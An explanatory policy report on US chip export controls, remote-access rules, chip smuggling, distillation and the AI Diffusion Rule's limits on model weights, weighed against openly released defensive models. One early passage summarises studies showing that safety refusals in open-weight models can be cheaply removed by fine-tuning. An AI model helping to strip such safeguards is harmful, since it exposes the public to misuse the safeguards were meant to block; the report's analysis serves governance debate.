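# Chip-level controls on AI and openly released defensive models: can they coexist?

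## Two strategies: limiting chips and spreading defensive models

Chip-level controls on AI are rules, or technical features inside processors, that restrict who can obtain the specialised chips behind modern AI, where those chips are located, and what they compute. Open release means publishing a finished AI model so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Governments and researchers who worry about dangerous AI have mostly pursued chip controls. Many technology companies and software developers favour open release, partly because it gives capable tools to people who defend computer systems. A few people want both, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His strategy, which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is to speed up technologies that favour defence and spread them widely, and he has paired it with a proposal for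 a pause enforced through hardware.

Whether the two strategies can coexist depends a good deal on how many chips it takes to train a model and how many it takes to run one.

### What publishing a model means

Current AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them, in some cases a trillion or more. During training, the network makes a prediction, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats across an enormous body of text or other data. This takes computing power, or compute, which usually comes from AI chips in data centres. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the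 evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

Training produces a file of weights. Running the model, called inference, means loading that file onto chips, which calculate an answer to each input. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a small amount of data to add or remove some behaviour. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which takes far less compute than training from scratch.

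*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the compute needed to develop and run AI models. Training is the most compute-intensive stage of development, and later enhancements such as fine-tuning typically need much less. Generating a single answer takes almost no compute by comparison, but popular services answer so many requests that running models already used most of the world's AI compute when the paper was written. Training a model still takes more compute than a single organisation uses to run it, and this is the relevant comparison for a hospital or small software firm that wants to run a model for its own protection.

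A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can monitor requests for abuse, filter inputs and outputs, and ban users. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Developers of both kinds add safeguards, such as trained refusals, input filters and account bans, to stop a model from helping with harm. Only the trained refusals are part of the published weights. The filters and bans operate on the developer's servers, so they don't affect someone who runs the weights on their own hardware.

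The refusals don't last long either, because they depend on the model's weights, which the new owner can change. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of compute. Yang and colleagues managed a similar reversal with roughly a hundred training examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens the safeguards. Zhan and colleagues stripped the protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. That developer could withdraw the service, but the publisher of an open model can't recall the copies, which spread within days of a release. According to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already hosts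 thousands of versions with every guardrail deliberately removed.

Once a model is published, nobody can recall it, because that would mean finding every copy on every private disk, including renamed or altered ones.

### Why regulators look at chips

Chips and model weights are very different inputs to AI. Sastry and colleagues attribute the appeal of controlling chips to four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to ship them and each chip can be in only one place at a time. They are quantifiable because engineers can count them and state their speed. Finally, few firms make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names the main firms in the supply chain as Nvidia for design, TSMC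 in Taiwan for fabrication, and ASML in the Netherlands among the makers of manufacturing equipment. It adds that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them should not affect phones, cars and washing machines.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some narrow models are dangerous even though they need little compute, and they advise regulators to exempt small-scale computing altogether. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a more gradual problem. Chips and algorithms both improve, so the amount of hardware needed for any particular dangerous capability falls every year, and a control meant to block that capability has to widen to keep up. This complicates combining chip controls with open defensive models, because a threshold that exempts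 a hospital's server today may later have to be lowered far enough to cover it.

### Measuring a chip

Any threshold needs a unit. The one in US law is total processing performance, or TPP, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, defines it as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually just the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it puts different formats on one scale. In the example that accompanies the definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence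 Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. That figure, 4,800, is the line at which a data-centre chip enters the most tightly controlled class. (Slower chips can land there too if they pack enough performance into a small area of silicon.)

The Nvidia H100, the standard data-centre AI chip of 2023, scores 15,832 under the regulation, a little over three times the threshold. For the version that plugs into Nvidia's own server boards, NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A footnote marks that speed as "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The regulation requires the speed without sparsity, which a later NVIDIA datasheet puts at half, so the calculation is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.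 The 8-bit figures (3,958, halved, times 8) give the same result. Using the 16-bit speed without halving it would wrongly give 31,664.

BIS has since set other thresholds based on TPP. Under a January 2026 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), applications to sell certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 to China can get case-by-case review, where they previously faced a presumption of denial. Another rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access, which means renting the use of chips in a data centre elsewhere. It applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s.

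TPP limits restrict a chip's speed, regardless of its use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 whether it trains a model to write malware or runs one to analyse malware.

### Four kinds of control

The oldest type of chip control governs who may obtain chips. It includes export controls, which require a licence to send goods or technology to certain countries or users, and the remote-access rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

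Sales rules become less effective once a chip has been shipped, so there are also controls on where chips are. In location verification, a chip replies to a signal from servers at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be, which is enough to show, for example, that it is not in China. The procedure need not reveal what the chip is doing.

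A control can also limit what chips compute. One version caps the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, since training a frontier model requires a very large group of chips that communicate constantly. O'Gara and colleagues point out that such a cap could block high-risk training without affecting smaller training jobs or the ordinary running of models. A more ambitious version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), uses a tamper-resistant unit, attached to the chip, that checks the instructions and data passing through and can enforce rules about them.

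The bluntest control determines whether a chip can run at all. Under an operating licence, which the technical literature calls offline licensing, a chip can do a fixed amount of work or run for a fixed time. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops.

These four kinds are at very different stages. Export controls are law. CNAS judged in 2024 that country-level location checks were ready to implement. Licences and on-chip rules are mostly designs on paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and places on-chip metering of compute among those that still need research and development. CNAS notes, however, that some chip firms already sell operating licences that let the firms deactivate certain features remotely.

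### The case for spreading defensive models

A defensive model here means one that somebody uses or adapts to protect systems or people, for instance by analysing an intrusion or fixing software flaws. The term describes how the model is used, so a defensive model could still be harmful in other hands.

The argument for publishing defensive models starts with the range of defenders, which includes banks, power companies, school districts, hospital IT departments and volunteers who maintain code that much of the internet depends on. No authority has a list of them, and many don't know they are defenders until something breaks. A scheme that grants access by application will reach the large and well-connected ones first. The records of a break-in also contain passwords, customer files and a map of the network's weak spots, and an organisation may be unwilling, or legally unable, to send them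 to an outside company's server. It can instead analyse them with an open-weight model on its own computers. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face offers a way to check these claims.

Industry has also pressed this argument. On 24 July 2026, thirty-two companies and organisations issued a joint statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises. The signatories argued that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They also warned that having only a few closed models creates single points of failure. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories have interests at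 stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which these models would run. OpenAI also signed, although *MAIAM* counts it among the companies that favour keeping frontier models closed. The two positions are compatible if "open" means models some distance behind the best.

Open-weight models are six months to a year behind the closed frontier, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A defender who relies on an open model is therefore about even with attackers who use open models, and probably behind any attacker who has found a way to misuse a better closed one.

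### The worry

Opponents answer that attackers can download the same models. The signatories of the July statement conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control at release and modified versions are hard to trace. Good and bad uses overlap especially closely in cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Finding these flaws helps maintainers repair them, but it also helps attackers exploit them. Criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

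Two disagreements underlie this debate. The first is over whether attackers could get a comparable model without the release, from another country's developers or by theft. If they could, withholding the weights mostly hurts defenders, but if not, publishing them gives attackers a tool they would otherwise lack. The second is over how quickly each side can use the model. A defender has to find a flaw, write a repair and get it installed everywhere, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine, so the same tool may be worth more to the attacker in the short run even if it leaves software safer in the end. Researchers have not settled either question in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows that publishing some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

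### Four steps

An open defensive model reaches the person who needs it only if someone trains it, someone publishes the weights, someone adapts it to the defensive task, and someone runs it. These steps require very different amounts of compute.

O'Gara and colleagues estimate that training at the frontier can occupy more than 100,000 H100s. Publishing a model means uploading a file, which takes no AI chips, so only a rule about weights can stop it directly. Adapting a model can be very cheap, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2 showed, though serious specialisation costs more. Running a model falls in between, and the memory it needs gives a rough figure. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a 70-billion-weight model fills 140 gigabytes, and NVIDIA markets a linked pair of H100 cards with 188 gigabytes for models of up to that size. A trillion-weight model compressed to 8 bits per weight fills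 1,000 gigabytes, or thirteen ordinary H100s with 80 gigabytes each, before any working space. That is perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars of equipment, which is well beyond a volunteer's budget but thousands of times less than the training run uses.

In principle, a control could restrict the training step without affecting a defender's thirteen chips. Some controls don't make this distinction. For example, a chip that stops working without a licence also stops for a hospital. Each measure, from export rules to removing dangerous knowledge from models, should therefore be assessed by which of the four steps it affects, which can differ from what its designers intended. A rule aimed only at training also affects which open models are available to adapt, and a rule aimed only at chip sales also affects the price of running them.

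## US chip export controls and the Chinese open models that appeared under them

Export controls are the only chip-level control with a record long enough to judge. American officials wrote them to keep Chinese AI companies short of chips, but while the controls were in force, Chinese companies became the leading publishers of open-weight models. Their strong recent releases include DeepSeek V4-Pro, from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek; GLM-5.2, from Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI; and Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI.

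### From the first rule to the H200 licences

Before 2022, US officials had restricted chipmaking equipment and a few named companies, such as Huawei. BIS first controlled advanced AI chips as a class on 7 October 2022. Morrison Foerster describes the long-run aim as stopping companies based in China from getting the compute they need to develop and deploy frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes. Officials tightened the rule in October 2023. According to Quartz (2026), companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries have needed a licence since that November, wherever in the world they take delivery. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Federal Register, 2024) extended US control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

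Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed inside the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of one of these, the H20, between its introduction in 2024 and April 2025, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licences for the H20 too, and in July it relented. By then the Chinese government had its own reasons to limit the trade, and it restricted H20 imports itself. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* describes a wider Chinese ban on American AI chips, meant to create a market for domestic ones. The shortage of Nvidia chips in China since mid-2025 has therefore been partly Beijing's doing, which makes it harder to attribute everything that followed to US controls.

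The largest relaxation came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The January 2026 rule that carried this out (Federal Register, 2026) attached conditions to the new case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, a US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year.

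In July 2026, the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US licensed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. That condition is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

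On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping to China, which AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) took as a sign of trouble for the licensing deal between the two governments. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the preceding quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). At $25,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for H100s in its smuggling cases, that is just under 100,000 chips, or fewer if H200s cost more. Legal sales to China in 2026 therefore reached perhaps a tenth of what they could have.

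### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until this autumn, US export controls let a Chinese company remotely use chips that it could not buy. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the controls therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers in a country to which the chips themselves could not be shipped.

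The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap without treating every rental as an export. BIS has authority over the supply of American chips, so the licence requirement falls on anyone who knowingly exports, re-exports or transfers them for use in a data centre that provides significant compute to Chinese companies. The requirement also applies if the customers are from Macau or an embargoed country, or if their ultimate parent has its headquarters in any of these places. The threshold is 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, which equals 758 H100s, or about 95 standard eight-chip servers. The conversions in Epoch AI's case table imply that an Nvidia B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, so around 300 B200s reach the threshold.

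Several details make the threshold harder to avoid. The total counts chips across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked so they can work as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. The requirement also covers later changes of use, as when a data centre that bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks begins renting them to a Chinese laboratory. It applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers too, however small a proportion they make up. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the counting method as matters industry should comment on, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

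Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that must keep buying new chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of past rental arrangements contestable, so some of this may end up in court.

The rule also adds a more conventional restriction, requiring exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries carry a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

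CyberScoop also quotes the rule's stated purpose of hindering companies in countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.) The rule's test measures how much hardware a customer can use, whether for training or anything else. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that a frontier training run can occupy more than 100,000 H100s, so the limit of 758 is less than 1% of that. But 758 H100s could hold 58 copies of a trillion-weight model, at thirteen chips a copy, and a popular Chinese chatbot with users across Asia could easily need more. Any service of that size would need a licence even if its operator never trained anything abroad.

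### Smuggled chips

Smugglers evaded the sales restrictions on a large scale, though the exact scale is unknown. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The report modelled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest lots from resellers in third countries. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud provider as a front, order large volumes directly from server makers, and send some of the chips on to China. The report chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to produce a distribution of totals.

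CNAS extrapolated its smuggling estimate from cases that journalists had found, so its range is wide. In its one rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024 if the sellers were telling the truth. Its median estimate is that smuggling supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

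Epoch AI made a new estimate of chip smuggling in April 2026, with more cases and another year of data. It combined two estimates, one based on evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on evidence of chips on sale inside China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI compute in China. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's figure of 169,000 chips is close to CNAS's, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because Epoch AI based its model of the resale market partly on CNAS's.

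Most of the uncertainty in the estimate of diverted chips comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have noticed around a quarter of these chips, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total, so the estimate would fall considerably if either allegation were much exaggerated.

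One case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The other case led to a US prosecution in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the charges against a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Epoch AI identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia, acting at the defendants' direction and posing as the end user, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, then repackaged many of them in unmarked boxes for China. They say at least $510 million worth was diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

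The indictment alleges that the defendants showed auditors thousands of dummy servers, and that surveillance cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the fakes before a Commerce Department inspection. The defendants are presumed innocent, and no court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, they show the weakness of a control that depends on an inspector looking at boxes in a warehouse, which is the main argument for having chips report their own location.

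The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Assuming each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that would be around a million H100s. This number is in the upper part of Epoch AI's range, although it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

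### Rented chips

Using chips remotely in data centres abroad was an easier way around the sales rules than smuggling. The Institute for Security and Technology describes remote access as a path of least resistance, and Epoch AI left it out of its totals because it was generally legal. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, through an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 B200s.

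Both deals would exceed the new threshold. INF Tech was using nearly eight times the limit, if all its chips are counted as B200s. Tencent's arrangement is about fifty times the limit and equals roughly 38,000 H100s, enough for a serious training run. A start-up with a few hundred older chips would still be under the limit.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips outright for their overseas subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, which left it unclear whether such subsidiaries needed licences. One unnamed industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips may have moved in the following year, according to investingLive (2026). The figure deserves less weight than the smuggling estimates because it rests on one person's account.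 On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the subsidiaries did need licences and, in its view, always had.

Chinese developers clearly trained their open models mostly on Nvidia hardware, at least until recently. CNAS counted 22 notable models that were built entirely in China by 2025 and whose training hardware was public, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips. This evidence covers companies and national totals, but it doesn't identify the chips used to train DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. It therefore doesn't show how much each of those models relied on smuggled, rented or legally bought hardware. Moonshot does seem to depend heavily on computing power abroad, judging by what it expects would happen without it.

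### Distillation

Developers can also use fewer chips through distillation, by sending many questions to someone else's stronger model and training their own on the answers. Answers that include worked reasoning are particularly useful, because the new model learns from a finished solution and doesn't have to find one by trial and error. The other company's chips have already done much of the computation. Chip controls do little to prevent this because the hardware never leaves the American company's data centre, and the buyer looks like any other paying customer.

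The defence against distillation therefore falls to the companies that own the stronger models. OpenAI and Anthropic have been tightening their safeguards, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that this has slowed Chinese developers. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters (weights), in November. A person familiar with the matter said that the safeguards were part of the reason for the delay. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. By the company's own comparison, a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of two to three trillion. Getting more from a smaller model is another response to scarcity.

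Distillation also weakens any claim about what chip controls alone achieved. Chinese developers used American compute indirectly while they could buy answers from American models. If their progress slows now, the chip rule and the safeguards will both have contributed, and outsiders will struggle to separate their effects. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats them as a single constraint.

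### Did the controls fail?

US chip export controls were meant to deny China advanced AI, but Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models while the controls were in force. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* calls the American barriers on chips porous, citing the gray market and the use of foreign cloud vendors. Enforcement was small relative to the trade it was meant to stop. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three smuggling cases were more than double BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls.

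China's total compute helps to explain how its laboratories could release strong models despite a large national disadvantage in chips. Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled compute at about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, so China held roughly 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about two million H100-equivalents. That is twenty times the 100,000 chips that O'Gara and colleagues associate with a frontier training run. A well-funded laboratory can still train a good model under a shortage on this scale. The shortage mostly limits how many laboratories can do so at once, how many experiments they can run beforehand, and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

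The other reading is that Chinese laboratories would have matched or overtaken the American ones if they could have bought chips freely. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis supports this with production figures. Even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's, and importing three million H200s in a single year would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at up to twice the manufacturer's, and a customer who pays double for a smuggled server presumably has no equally good domestic alternative. Open Chinese models have also stayed behind. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year, as one would expect if the controls imposed a delay.

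The second of the two readings fits the evidence better, though only as a claim about delay. The smuggling estimates make it hard to believe that the controls cut China off from the restricted chips. Strong Chinese models don't show that the controls had no effect, because nobody can observe what the same laboratories would have trained with several times as many chips. The gap between American and Chinese models could also have other causes, such as investment and the supply of experienced researchers, and Beijing's own import restrictions make the effect of the US controls harder to isolate.

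The November rule is closer to a test, because it removes a supply that some laboratories relied on. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expects that to stretch to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to The Business Times. One of the people who described GLM-5.5's delay said the new restrictions could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. These forecasts come from unnamed sources, and a company that hopes to see a rule softened has a motive to stress the damage. Still, they are specific, and they are consistent with SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag for Chinese models at up to nine months.

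Chinese laboratories could reduce the rule's effect. SemiAnalysis expects them to move training back to China and run their models overseas. This would make sense under the rule, because a large training run needs its chips in constant communication, whereas a company can serve customers from many small, separate sites, each below the threshold. Training in China would then have to rely on smuggled chips, the H20s and H200s already in the country, and Huawei's chips.

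### The effect on open weights

A control that slows Chinese laboratories also slows the leading suppliers of open weights, which is a drawback for anyone who wants defenders to have good models they can run themselves. This affects future models, not those already released. Copies of DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 will keep working, and a hospital that has downloaded one can keep using and adapting it.

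Moonshot's forecast gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose each new open model trails the closed frontier by some number of months at release, and the frontier then keeps moving until the next release. If a supplier releases a model every six months, a defender who always uses its latest one is on average three months further behind than on release day, and six months at worst. If the supplier releases one every year, those figures are six and twelve months. Doubling the interval therefore puts the defender about three more months behind on average, provided the new models are as good on arrival as they would otherwise have been. Several suppliers releasing at different times would offset much of this delay, but the same shortage affects all the Chinese suppliers at once, and the models themselves may be weaker.

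People who fear open release will see the same delay as a benefit, since attackers download these models too. Chip controls affect both groups because they limit training, before anyone knows who will use the model. Whether the delay helps or hurts defenders overall depends on how many attackers could get something better elsewhere. The best-resourced attackers probably can, by using stolen accounts or building their own tools, but a school district's IT department can't. If so, the delay hurts defenders more than the attackers who matter most, and it helps mainly against less capable criminals.

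The rule also affects running the models, though less visibly. A Brazilian bank or a Malaysian hospital that wants thirteen H100s for its own protection now falls under a licence requirement aimed at smugglers, because it needs the same chips, while the local branch of an American company may be exempt. Renting chips may become cheaper, however. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of an Nvidia B300 fell 7%, to $7.19, between the end of October and late November, though a fall over so few weeks may have other causes.

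The chip controls do not stop developers outside China from filling the gap. American companies have far more chips than Moonshot or Z.AI and face none of these restrictions on training. For open defensive models to keep improving under tight controls, some of those companies would have to publish the weights of models close to their best, and doing so would have to be legal. The November rule repealed a January 2025 control on exporting model weights, but that control had never covered published weights, so the repeal did not change whether companies could legally publish them.

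## US rules on publishing model weights, from the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule to the 2026 dispute

The November rule repealed a control on model weights that BIS had issued in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a few days before President Biden left office. No other US rule has restricted both chips and model weights. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, describes the weight control as the first of its kind.

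### Chips and weights in one rule

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains why BIS wanted to control both chips and model weights. A government that can't buy thousands of advanced chips can't train a leading model, but it could still steal the weights from a company that has trained one, and a single leak would be enough.

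The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. Companies from 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, could generally buy the chips once they had certified how they would use them. Nothing changed for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Buyers elsewhere could get small orders without a licence if the exporter notified BIS, while larger orders counted against a national quota unless the buyer met BIS's security standards. The small-order exception would have covered a Malaysian hospital that wanted thirteen H100s. The November 2026 rule removed several of these exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster, and the hospital would now need a licence.

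The rule added the weights of any model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations (individual additions and multiplications) to the list of controlled goods and technology, as entry 4E091. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally approve applications for the 18 partner countries and refuse the rest. The rule did not restrict using models over the internet, so a customer in Kenya could still send questions to a closed American model.

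The entry also shows how to count operations. For a simple layer with N weights, one piece of training data takes 2N operations on the way forward and 4N on the way back, when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes

$$\text{operations} = 6ND$$

Engineers use the same formula as an approximation for language models, with D as the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Training a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. A trillion-weight model that used all its weights on every token would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. An H100 performs at most 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them would need 117 days at peak speed to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and perhaps two or three times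 as long in practice.

### A threshold that followed the best open model

Entry 4E091 did not apply to published weights, however much compute their training had used. A company could also download an open model, train it further and keep the result private, and the entry would not cover the new weights unless the extra training was very large.

The best open model also set the threshold for closed ones. Let C be the number of operations that someone using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer than C operations was exempt, so the effective threshold was

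$$T = \max\left(10^{26},\ C\right)$$

and the allowance for further training of an open model was

$$A = \max\left(2.5 \times 10^{25},\ 0.25\,C\right)$$

Suppose a company published a model that would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match. The threshold for closed models would triple, and the allowance for adapting open ones would rise to 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. BIS specified that C should not fall when algorithms improve, so a better algorithm could not bring an exempt model back under control. (The introduction to the rule gives the fixed part of the allowance as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The entry itself has 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is a quarter of the basic threshold.)

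The reasoning was that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. The entry didn't require the best published model to be American, so a release from DeepSeek could have freed American companies to export closed weights. If open models had caught up with the best closed ones, the weight control would have covered almost nothing.

Counting operations is an imperfect way to compare models, though. According to the rule's introduction, BIS believed that closed developers had private algorithms that got more ability out of the same amount of compute. A developer with such an algorithm could use fewer than C operations to train a model better than the best open one. The entry would have exempted that model, even though it was the kind BIS wanted to protect. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became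 available.

The entry also covered distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model was closed, its own training operations counted too. A small model trained on the answers of a closed model that had taken 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could therefore cross the threshold. This affected only developers who kept their weights private, because the entry did not cover models with published weights, however they were made. The Chinese laboratories that have benefited most from distillation mostly publish their weights.

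### Why BIS exempted published weights

The AI Diffusion Rule did not control published model weights, partly because US export rules generally don't apply to published information. BIS also said it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Controlling weaker models would have achieved little, because foreign developers already offered equivalents.

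BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks, and it promised to keep watching. Open weights let small research groups study model safety and work on defences against threats such as cyberattacks, and they let governments and independent researchers examine models for dangers. They also let small companies build products that the big developers hadn't thought of or lacked the expertise for. BIS noted that small firms had made many of the leading translation applications this way.

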